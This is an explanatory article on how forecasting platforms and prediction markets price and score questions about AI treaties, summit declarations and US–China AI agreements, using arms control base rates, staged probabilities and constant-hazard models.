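# Forecasting international AI treaties, summit declarations and development pauses

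## What is being forecast, where, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events, with written rules for settling each question. On prediction markets, people buy and sell bets on an event, and the price serves as the probability. Since 2021, both have carried questions about whether governments will conclude a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), endorse an AI declaration at a summit, or order a halt to training the most capable models, and whether the United States and China will make a commitment to each other on AI. Most of these events would take years to happen, if they happen at all, so many of the questions stay open for years and few have been settled so far.

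Metaculus' question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) has partly resolved. Metaculus, a platform where forecasters state probabilities and stake no money, opened it on 12 March 2024 with four branches, for 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. A branch resolves Yes only if both countries are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. On 8 October 2024, Metaculus displayed a forecast of 1% for the 2025 branch and 20% for the 2030 branch. It resolved the 2025 branch as No on 1 January 2025 because no such treaty existed.

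The value of the 1% forecast depends first on what would have counted as a Yes and where the figure came from, and then on its score.

### Kinds of event and degrees of legal force

Treaty questions concern agreements that create obligations under international law. Questions on summit declarations concern political texts that governments endorse at a meeting, and it is often uncertain which governments will sign. Bilateral questions concern two governments, usually those of the United States and China. In June 2026, Metaculus displayed a 9% chance of an agreement between the two to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Pause questions concern a halt to some or all frontier training, meaning training at or beyond the most capable level at the time. An open letter in 2023 brought this idea to a wide public. A pause is mandated if a government orders it, but not if a company stops voluntarily.

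The same piece of news can settle one of these questions and leave another untouched, because agreements differ so much in legal force. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Spoken readout.** One side gives its account of what the leaders told each other. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's own record of the meeting was short and gave little more detail, as jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.
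2. **Joint statement.** Both governments agree on a text and publish it. Each has now accepted the wording, though ordinarily without any legal obligation.
3. **Summit declaration.** The legal status is the same, but more governments take part and the list of endorsers is public.
4. **Signed treaty.** In the usual procedure a signature records that a government accepts the text and means to join.
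5. **Ratified treaty in force.** Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, often a minimum number of ratifications.

Readouts, joint statements and declarations all lack legal force, but each commits a government more publicly to particular wording than the one before. A mandated pause has no fixed place on this scale, because a government can order one under its own law without any international agreement, or a treaty could require one.

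Forecasts change with the legal form. In treaty law a "party" is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force. Metaculus has also run a related question that requires the United States and China only to sign. In October 2025, its collection page *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16% chance that the two countries would be party to an AI treaty by 2030 and a 26% chance that they would sign one by then. Signing should be more likely, since states normally sign before they ratify. Together the figures imply that a treaty signed by 2030 would have about a six in ten chance (16/26) of binding both countries by the same date, which looks high because the US Senate would normally have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. But the ratio deserves little weight, since only 22 people had forecast on the first question and 26 on the second, and they may not have been the same people.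 The signing forecast had been 35% in January 2025, when the question had 19 forecasters.

The probability of an agreement depends on its breadth as well as its form. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. A forecaster who shares that view can, without contradiction, give a low probability to an agreement that limits frontier development and a much higher one to a modest joint commitment, even if both would be joint statements.

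### Where the number comes from

Each forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability and may change it until the question closes. Metaculus combines these into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Because it is a median, one forecaster at 95% hardly shifts it, but a few people near the middle can on a question with only 22 forecasters. Metaculus excludes bots by default and hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, so that early guesses do not anchor later ones. A forecaster may answer one branch of a grouped question and skip the rest, so the figures for 2030 and 2040 may come from partly different people.

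*Less Noise, More Truth* explains that Metaculus forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. Metaculus says explicitly that it is not a prediction market. Only its administrators resolve questions, using the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide between Yes and No, which Metaculus likens to a legal contract. A question resolves as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them or rested on an assumption that failed. Ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored. This is a real possibility for questions about diplomacy, since two governments may describe the same meeting differently.

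On Manifold, the forecast is a price in mana, a play currency that users cannot turn into cash. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a trader who thinks the event 60% likely expects to gain on average by buying at any price below 0.60. An order trades first against other users' standing offers, then against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises the price of whatever people buy. A market can therefore show a probability even with very few traders. Any user may create a market, and the creator normally resolves it; moderators overrule the result only in exceptional circumstances. Two markets with nearly the same title can therefore resolve differently because different people decide the results.

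Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. On Polymarket a share costs between $0 and $1. If one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the orders match, and the winner will collect the combined $1. The site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask, or the price of the last trade if the gap between them exceeds $0.10.

That rule matters for unlikely events. Suppose the best bid on a treaty is $0.01 and the best ask is $0.09. The site would display 5%, although nobody has offered to trade at $0.05. If the gap were slightly wider, the site would display the price of the last trade, even if that trade was old.

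Kalshi pairs buyers in the same way, according to its *How are prices calculated?*, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, oversees it. In its guide for readers, Kalshi treats a contract at 63 cents as a 63% probability. It also lists fees, thin trading and limits on traders' capital among the reasons Yes and No prices may not add up to $1. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers or Takers*. They found that prices are informative and grow more accurate as a market nears its close, but also show a favourite–longshot bias, in which low-priced contracts win less often than their prices suggest.

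People in the prediction-market business disagree on whether money makes forecasts better. Kalshi argues that traders with money at stake have a reason to be accurate. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) argues that markets don't need real stakes, and cites an experiment that Servan-Schreiber ran more than 20 years ago. Neither party is neutral, since Kalshi runs a real-money exchange and Servan-Schreiber has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years.

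### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction is well calibrated, with events at 70% happening roughly 70% of the time. Calibration can be measured only across many questions, and it doesn't make forecasts very informative on its own. If one in ten questions resolves Yes, a forecaster who answers 10% to every one is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely.

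The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 (0.05²) if the event does not happen, and a 1% forecast scores about 0.98 (0.99²) if it does. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021.

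Metaculus does its own scoring with logarithms. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Higher is better. A 50% forecast scores 0, full certainty in the right answer would score 100, and every halving of p takes away another 100 points. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which puts the worst possible score at −897.

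| Forecast for Yes | Brier, event fails | Brier, event happens | Baseline, event fails | Baseline, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | +98.6 | −564 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | +92.6 | −332 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | +67.8 | −132 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Under both scores, lowering the forecast for an unlikely event gains a little if the event doesn't happen and loses much more if it does. A forecaster who says 1% instead of 5% gains about 6 baseline points each time the event doesn't happen and loses 232 when it does, so it takes about 39 gains to offset one loss. Under the Brier score, it takes about 32.

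Both scores are also "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating their honest beliefs. A simpler rule that awarded forecasters the probability they placed on the right answer would not be proper. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die. Under the simpler rule, someone who gives a 5% chance of rolling a six averages 0.80, while someone who gives the true figure of about 17% averages only 0.72. If platforms scored treaty questions that way, anyone who thought a treaty less likely than not would do best by answering 0%.

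On the 2025 branch of the US–China question, the Community Prediction received a baseline score of 98.2, the same score that the formula gives a steady forecast of about 1.2%. The average on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions was 13 as of November 2023. The community scored so far above that average because the question was easy and almost everybody gave nearly the same answer. Its peer score, which compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, was only 1.0. The essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) argues that even a perfect record on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, and that scores become informative only when different forecasters compete with each other.

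Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, so a forecast that stands for a month counts for more than one that stands for a day. A question about whether a treaty will be concluded by 2030 would resolve Yes as soon as one was concluded, even in 2027, but could resolve No only at the deadline. If the averaging stopped on the day of a Yes, forecasters could improve their average scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by giving a score of zero to each day between an early Yes and the scheduled close.

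Its worked example is an employee who has a 20% chance of being dismissed this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% from then on. Without the added zeros, the honest forecast scores 36 points on average, while opening at 99% scores 68. With the zeros, the honest forecast scores 56 and the inflated one 48. The correction also lowers the score of anyone who correctly forecasts an early treaty, because if the question resolves Yes years before the deadline, most of the scores being averaged are zeros.

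## From a slow negotiation to a probability by a date

Careful forecasters start with a set of similar past treaty negotiations, called the reference class, and look for its base rate, meaning how often those negotiations ended in a treaty. They then split the process into stages, estimate the chance of getting through each one, and multiply those chances. Finally, they account for the deadline, because the answer to a question with a 2030 deadline is still No if the treaty enters into force in 2031.

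### Choosing the past cases

The choice of reference class can change the forecast more than any later step. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, or about six a decade. That count covers the whole world and agreements of every strength, and nearly 40% of them have no oversight. A treaty that controls or monitors AI development would probably need some way to check compliance, and agreements with independent verification are much rarer. States concluded 17 of them in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The expected rate is therefore one or two a year if based on the 1990s, but one every ten years if based on the following two decades. These figures include treaties between any states on any weapon, so the rate for one pair of countries and one technology must be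 lower.

Wan and colleagues think rivals reach verified agreements only when they trust each other and both feel very vulnerable, a combination they say disappeared after the 1990s. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and concluded that trust makes talks smoother but isn't essential, since states join arms control treaties when it serves their interests. Both accounts make timing decisive, so the recent scarcity of agreements is a better guide than the 1990s until relations between the major powers change.

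A forecaster can also look for treaties with content similar to the proposed one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI. Talks on START opened in 1982, and the treaty entered into force in December 1994. Its fixed term of 15 years should have made it quicker to negotiate, because Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or a short expected life. START still took about nine years to negotiate. But one treaty is too small a sample for a base rate, and the talks ran through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

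Some features of an AI treaty should lower the estimate. In Bennett's research, the factor most strongly associated with failure was difficulty separating a technology's civil and military uses. Verification made it harder to agree on a text, but made the finished treaty more effective. Rules about behaviour, such as a ban on tests, were easier to agree on than limits on quantities. A ban on one dangerous kind of training would therefore have better prospects than a cap on computing power, but either would involve chips and software with enormous civilian use.

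### How long treaties take

Bennett's database gives dates for ten arms control treaties. The table lists six of them, from quickest to slowest. The table counts time from the official start of negotiations. For most treaties, the database gives only the year.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | Entry into force | Length of talks | Wait after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1962 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | Over 1 year | 2 months |
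| New START (US–Russia) | 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | About 1 year | 10 months |
| Landmines (Ottawa) | 1996 | Sept 1997 | Mar 1999 | About 1 year | 17 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | 1965 | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | About 3 years | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons | 1984 | Sept 1992 | Apr 1997 | About 8 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1993 | Sept 1996 | Never | 2–3 years | Over 30 years so far |

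States usually sign soon after they agree on a text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, opened for signature in January 1993, four months after negotiators adopted it.

Counting from the official start of negotiations makes many of these treaties look faster than they were. Ireland proposed a non-proliferation agreement in 1958, seven years before formal talks began. Negotiators had a draft convention on chemical weapons in 1968, 16 years before formal talks on that treaty. Bennett concludes that most arms control treaties are decades in the making, and that people do the technical work in advance in the hope that politics will one day allow a deal. So a forecaster who sees no formal talks on AI should ask how much of this earlier work exists before assuming that the process has not begun.

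How long a treaty takes to enter into force after it is agreed depends largely on whose ratification it needs. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to ratify it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs every nuclear-armed state, among others, and so has never entered into force. A few very slow cases also pull up the average wait, so the median is a better guess for a typical treaty. For 21 agreements that do not mainly concern intellectual property, Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* gives a mean wait of 3.42 years and a median of 1.86.

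For a question that requires both the United States and China to be parties, the date that matters is when the treaty binds both, which can be long after it enters into force. The three treaties that entered into force within about three years of the start of formal talks never included both countries. China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty and has no part in New START, and neither country has joined the landmine convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds both, but China joined only in 1992, some 27 years after talks began. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 13 years to bind both. A question asking whether both countries would be parties within three years would therefore have resolved No for all six treaties.

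Faster treaty negotiations can leave out major powers. In 2007 a group of states left the deadlocked UN talks on cluster munitions and set up their own, with a two-year deadline and majority voting in place of a veto. Those talks produced a convention with 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. If a similar coalition forms on AI, a forecaster should raise the odds of some treaty but hardly change the odds of one that binds both the United States and China.

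### The negotiations that are missing

Tables like this one leave out most of the failures. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for how many states had ratified them, how well states complied and how much harm they prevented, so the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the only one that never entered into force. The table omits the proposed treaty to end production of fissile material for nuclear weapons because India and Pakistan blocked it. It also omits the attempts to restrict anti-satellite weapons between the 1960s and the 1980s.

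Counting only finished treaties distorts the estimate in two ways. Suppose ten negotiations begin, five produce a treaty after three years on average, and the other five never produce one. Someone who looks only at the treaties learns that negotiations take three years, but not that half of them fail. Successful negotiations also look quicker than they are, because talks that will eventually succeed after 20 years are not in the sample yet. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* measured how long 88 regional trade agreements took to conclude, but the puzzle they began from was the worldwide Doha round of trade talks, which had gone on for more than a decade with no end in sight. Statisticians correct for this by keeping unfinished talks in the sample and recording each as lasting at least as long as it has so far.

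Few researchers have collected the data that such a correction requires. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 agreements because so little systematic work existed. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) used 168 agreements to study what makes talks longer, and found that when an intergovernmental organisation makes the first proposal, security talks last longer and other talks are shorter. But a dataset of agreements can't show what share of proposals fail. Ratification has been studied even less. Onderco and Vignoli describe their *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2025) as the first comprehensive study of how multilateral disarmament treaties are ratified.

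### Multiplying the stages

Because the success rate of whole negotiations is unknown, forecasters often break the process into steps. For example, a forecaster in December 2026 might estimate the chance that the United States and China will both be party to an AI treaty by 1 January 2030. Some illustrative figures are a 30% chance that the two countries open formal negotiations within the next few months, a 40% chance that such negotiations produce a text, and a 50% chance that both countries ratify it. Multiplying these gives 6% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5).

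That is the chance that these talks ever lead to a treaty. If a quarter of successful talks like these would finish within the three years available, the chance of a treaty by the deadline is 1.5%. People easily forget this last step because the chain of stages seems complete once it reaches a treaty.

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each stage assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the US Senate approves an AI treaty seems tiny today, but it would be much higher for a treaty that a president had already negotiated and signed. Using today's impression at every stage counts the same political obstacle several times. Adding stages can also make the final estimate too low, since five stages at 80% each leave only 33%. A chain describes only one route. The two countries could instead join a treaty that others had negotiated, such as the Council of Europe's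 convention on AI, and a forecaster has to add that chance separately.

### A constant hazard rate

A much simpler model leaves out the stages and treats the treaty as an event that could happen at any moment. Its only parameter is the hazard rate h, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

To get from h to a probability by a date, divide the time left, T, into n short slices of equal length. The chance of a treaty in any one slice is about hT/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices without one is

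(1 − hT/n)ⁿ.

As the slices get shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−hT). The chance that the treaty does happen is whatever remains:

P(event by T) = 1 − exp(−hT).

With a hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance over three years is 5.8%, almost the same as simply adding 2% three times. Over 30 years it is 45%, well short of the 60% that adding would give, because the event can happen for the first time only once. Rearranging the formula turns a displayed forecast back into a yearly rate:

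h = −ln(1 − P)/T.

This helps compare forecasts with different deadlines. It also gives a standard for judging changes in a forecast, since a forecast with a fixed deadline should drift down even if nothing happens.

### The US–China question, 2024 to 2025

Metaculus displayed a 20% chance on 8 October 2024 that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2030. The title asks about a treaty "in the following years", which could mean by the end of 2030. But the 2025 branch resolved on 1 January 2025, so the deadline for the 2030 branch is 1 January 2030. That left 5.23 years, and the formula gives

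h = −ln(0.80)/5.23 = 0.0427,

or about 4.3% a year. If the rate stayed the same, the forecast should have fallen as follows.

| Date displayed | Years left | Constant-hazard forecast | Forecast on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | 5.23 | 20% (starting point) | 20% |
| 4 July 2025 | 4.50 | 17.4% | 19% |
| Mid-October 2025 | 4.22 | 16.5% | 16% |

The last figure comes from the list of similar questions beside RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (2023). The site rounds to whole percentages, so the starting forecast could have been anywhere from 19.5% to 20.5%, which puts the expected figure between about 16% and 17%. The passage of time is enough to explain the whole fall over the year, even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about a treaty.

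But this doesn't mean the forecasters were following the formula. In July the forecast was still above the constant-hazard line, and it fell three points in little more than three months. With only 22 forecasters, a few people returning to the question could have caused that. Someone who leaves a 20% forecast unchanged for a year in effect raises the yearly rate, here from 4.3% to 5.3%. The 2035 branch also fell slightly more than a constant rate would imply, from 30% to 25% rather than to about 27%.

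The 1% forecast for the 2025 branch covered 85 days, which works out at 4.3% a year, the same rate as the 2030 branch. The match is partly luck, because a forecast rounded to 1% could imply anything from about 2% to 6% a year. The forecasts of 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040 imply that the rate falls after 2030, to about 2.7% a year from 2030 to 2035 and 2.1% a year from 2035 to 2040. A constant rate of 4.3% a year would have given 35% by 2035 and 48% by 2040.

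A falling rate can be reasonable, because a forecaster may be unsure whether the two governments will ever agree. If they haven't agreed by 2030, that is evidence that they never will, and the estimate for later years should fall.

A constant rate that gives a 4.3% chance in the first 85 days is harder to defend. A treaty has to be negotiated and ratified, so with no talks under way the chance in the next few months should be close to zero. Suppose every treaty takes three years from the opening of talks to ratification by both countries. In October 2024, talks would have had to begin within 2.23 years to meet the deadline, and a year later within 1.23 years. If talks are equally likely to begin at any time, a forecast of 20% should have fallen to about 12%, not 16%. On this model, the forecasters had either become more optimistic or never allowed enough time for negotiation and ratification.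 The conclusion that time alone explains the fall therefore depends on assuming a constant rate, which suits a sudden announcement better than a ratified treaty.

The formula is still a helpful check on larger movements. The forecast that the two countries would sign a treaty by 2030, a lower bar, was 35% on 26 December 2024 on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. By 4 June 2026 a forecast for a "US-China AI Treaty", which the number of comments and forecasters suggests is the same question, stood at 12% in the list beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*. Passing time would have brought 35% down only to about 26%, so here forecasters really had changed their minds. (Market prices need a further correction, because traders' money is tied up until the deadline.)

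### When the rate changes

If the hazard rate varies, hT in the formula becomes the total of the rates over the time left. Two questions with the same time left can then warrant very different forecasts, depending on which events fall in that period.

Summits are the clearest case, because leaders' meetings produce commitments on dates that forecasters can often know in advance. Recent agreements between the United States and China are examples, although none is a treaty. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). At the summit of September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).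 They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

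A year-long question might cover two summits, one after six months and one just before the deadline, each with a 10% chance of producing the agreement. The forecast should then be 19% until the first summit. If that summit fails, the forecast should drop to 10% at once and stay there until the second. A forecast that also started at 19% but assumed a constant rate would fall to 10% just before the first summit and almost to zero just before the second. So a forecast can stay flat even when forecasters are paying attention.

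Changes of government shift the rate for longer. The official US–China dialogue on AI began in Geneva in 2024 under President Biden. According to Sandia National Laboratories, President Trump's inauguration then brought an approach that put innovation first and sought to keep regulation from holding back the industry. Even so, Metaculus still displayed a 19% forecast for a treaty nearly six months after the inauguration. On 19 November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

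The next US president takes office in January 2029, less than a year before the 2030 branch closes. New START took about two years from the first talks to entry into force, so even at that pace a new president could not begin and complete a treaty in time. Nearly all the chance of a Yes therefore depends on what the present administration starts. Its approaching end could help or hinder those negotiations. *Reelection and Renegotiation*, a formal model first drafted in 2016, treats an agreement made before an election as the starting point for any later renegotiation. In the model, the prospect of a new government can make negotiations succeed or fail, depending on the conditions.

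A shock could change political will much faster than an election. In July 2026 the factors listed on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* included the possibility that AI-related disasters would force governments to cooperate, along with several signs of US opposition. Suppose that the hazard rate for a treaty is 1% a year in normal times and 30% a year after a disaster, and that there is a 20% chance of a disaster very soon. Over three years the chance of a treaty is 3% without the disaster and 59% with it, which averages 14%. A steady rate of about 5% a year would also give 14%, although the rate is not 5% in either case. Most of the 14% comes from the possibility of a disaster, so the forecast should fall quickly towards 3% if none comes and jump if one does.

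### Forecasting the change in political will

In 2023 two linked forecasts tried to estimate the shock and the negotiation separately. The first concerned a possible agreement between the United States, China and other countries to ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Chip-based monitoring and inspections would verify compliance. The forecaster thought such a burdensome agreement would need a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks from AI would be high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable.

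Given such a moment among policy elites and the public in both countries, and a serious campaign for the agreement, the forecaster put the chance of serious US–China negotiations at about 40%. The forecaster multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would then follow. Both figures were judgements made by weighing considerations. The forecaster had searched for data on how often proposed international agreements succeed and was over 90% confident that no good dataset existed.

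The estimate of how long negotiations would take had more history behind it. It combined five reference classes:

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
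| Those proposed by a great power and related to security | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The forecaster shortened it to four, mainly because frightened governments should negotiate faster. The 90% range was two to eight years from the risk awareness moment to signature. The forecaster also gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or governments would informally follow most of it.

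The average depends heavily on the nuclear safeguards agreements, without which it would be 3.3 years. Their times run from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its safeguards began, whereas the times in the other classes end at signature. The forecaster acknowledged that some treaties appear in more than one class, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. All five classes also include only agreements that governments made, leaving out negotiations that failed.

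A deeper problem is that "serious" negotiations are defined as ones that would eventually succeed unless an AI catastrophe came first. This rules out the possibility that both sides negotiate in good faith for years and still fail, which a forecaster would want to allow for given the history of arms control. The 40% has to cover that risk as well, although neither of its two components was framed as a forecast of it.

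The second forecast was about when policy elites would have a risk awareness moment. The forecaster gave a 44% chance that one was already under way in the United States. For China, the figure was 57% in the main text and 54% in the summary. In a separate scenario, where the moment was still two or three years away, the chance that it would arrive by 2026 was 60%. The forecaster then used the four-year estimate for negotiations and concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of putting the agreement in place while it was still useful. The agreement could stop being useful if AI no longer needed large amounts of computing power, took political control, or became too deeply embedded in the economy to regulate. The forecast relied partly on a survey of predictions with a median date of 2045 for AI that transforms the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecaster didn't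 show how the 40% was calculated from these estimates.

Neither forecast gives a probability of a treaty by a particular date, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that a risk awareness moment had arrived by 1 January 2027 and that the median time to signature is four years, with the stated range and the roughly lognormal shape (a long tail of slow cases) that the first forecaster had in mind. About a quarter of successful negotiations would then produce a signature by 1 January 2030. Multiplying by the 40% chance of serious talks gives 10%, and multiplying that by the 60% chance of the moment itself gives 6%. Requiring ratification would lower this further, as would the first forecast's requirement that the public, not only policy elites, be alarmed.

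Three years later, nobody can score the 60% forecast for 2026 because neither forecaster specified a poll, vote or other observable event that would show whether a risk awareness moment had occurred. The second forecaster gave close to even odds that it had already happened in 2023. Within two days in November 2026, Trump spoke of joint guardrails with China and rejected global regulation, so a forecaster could cite his remarks as evidence either way.

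## Questions on a binding international AI treaty

Treaties are easier to check than shifts in political will because official records show which states have signed and ratified them, but forecasts about AI treaties vary widely with the wording of the question. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign an AI treaty before 2030. In the same month, Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative* (2023) stood at 50%, also for 2030. That agency would oversee transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

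A third forecast, from October 2025, gave only a 5% chance that by the end of 2030 the United States and China would have a formal, verifiable treaty or accord to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The figure comes from the list beside Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021).

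### How the wording moves the forecast

The table shows these three Metaculus forecasts with others on similar events.

| What would count as Yes | Deadline | Forecast | Displayed | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 35% | Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 | 19 |
| The same | Before 2030 | 26% | Oct 2025 | 26 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | 16% | Oct 2025 | 22 |
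| US and China sign a formal, verifiable treaty limiting AGI | End of 2030 | 5% | Oct 2025 | 54 |
| An agency like the IAEA oversees transformative AI | Before 2030 | 50% | Dec 2024 | 69 |
| At least three G7 countries join a new AI safety organisation | Before 2029 | 40% | Oct 2025 | 44 |
| The same | Before 2029 | 35% | July 2026 | 86 |

The three US–China forecasts from October 2025 are consistent. Nearly any treaty that satisfied the AGI question before 2030 would control or monitor AI development, so it would also satisfy the signing question. Such treaties can account for at most 5 of the signing question's 26 percentage points. The other 21 must come from treaties that include no verification, involve more countries or deal with something other than AGI.

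That is a lot of probability to give to weaker treaties, because these two governments usually put modest agreements in a statement rather than a treaty. Specialists who followed the talks in 2026 expected little in the way of treaties. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote before the September dialogue that nobody should expect an AI treaty from it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicted a process of at least one to two years that would not end in a single arms control treaty. By June 2026 the signing forecast had apparently dropped to 12%, which is much more consistent with 5% for the stricter treaty.

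The agency forecast is harder to reconcile with the others. For any two events A and B,

P(A happens without B) ≥ P(A) − P(B).

If the chance of an agency is 50% and the chance of a treaty that both countries sign is 35%, there must be at least a 15% chance of an agency without such a treaty. The minimum rises to 30% if both countries must be party to the treaty, which Metaculus put at 20% in October 2024. An agency without such a treaty is possible, because other governments could found one by themselves or the UN General Assembly could create one by resolution. But the IAEA was established by a treaty, and an agency without the two leading AI powers could hardly oversee transformative AI as the IAEA oversees nuclear material.

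The middle half of the forecasts ran from 20% to 65%, probably because the forecasters had different kinds of agency in mind. Someone who counts only an agency that inspects data centres should be near the bottom of that range, but a forecast near the top could be reasonable if a UN office with an advisory role is enough. Metaculus also ran a version with the same title that asked people for their own forecasts and their guesses at the crowd's median. In December 2024, its six forecasters gave the agency a 30% chance and guessed that the crowd would say 40%.

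The forecast for an organisation with three G7 members was lower than the one for an agency like the IAEA, even though such an organisation looks like a much lower bar. (The G7 is a group of seven large, rich democracies.) The earlier deadline and the date of the forecast explain some of the difference. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) gave a 43% chance that the G7 forecast would be above 52% on that day, and it was not. By mid-October the G7 forecast was 40% in the list beside RyanBeck's question, and by July 2026 Metaculus displayed 35%. At a constant hazard rate, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the forecast from 40% to about 32% by then, so the fall to 35% doesn't show new pessimism. The number of forecasters also nearly doubled over those nine months, and the newcomers may have held different views.

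On Manifold, by contrast, some prices contradicted each other. In December 2025, *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* stood at 64%, with 20 traders. It resolves Yes if a watchdog modelled on the IAEA comes into legal force before 31 May 2027, even without the United States or China. In the same month, another Manifold market gave a 40% chance of a global organisation responsible for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028. Almost any watchdog that satisfied the first market would also satisfy the second, which allows 19 more months.

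A trader could have bought No on the first market for about 0.36 mana and Yes on the second for about 0.40. The second share would pay 1 mana if the watchdog came into force, and the first would pay 1 mana if it did not, so the trader would spend 0.76 mana and collect at least 1. The opportunity was still there, which suggests that few people were comparing these prices, although anyone who bought many shares would have moved both prices and lost part of the profit. Manifold's version of the Metaculus agency question stood at 66% at the time, barely above the watchdog market, although it had two and a half more years to run.

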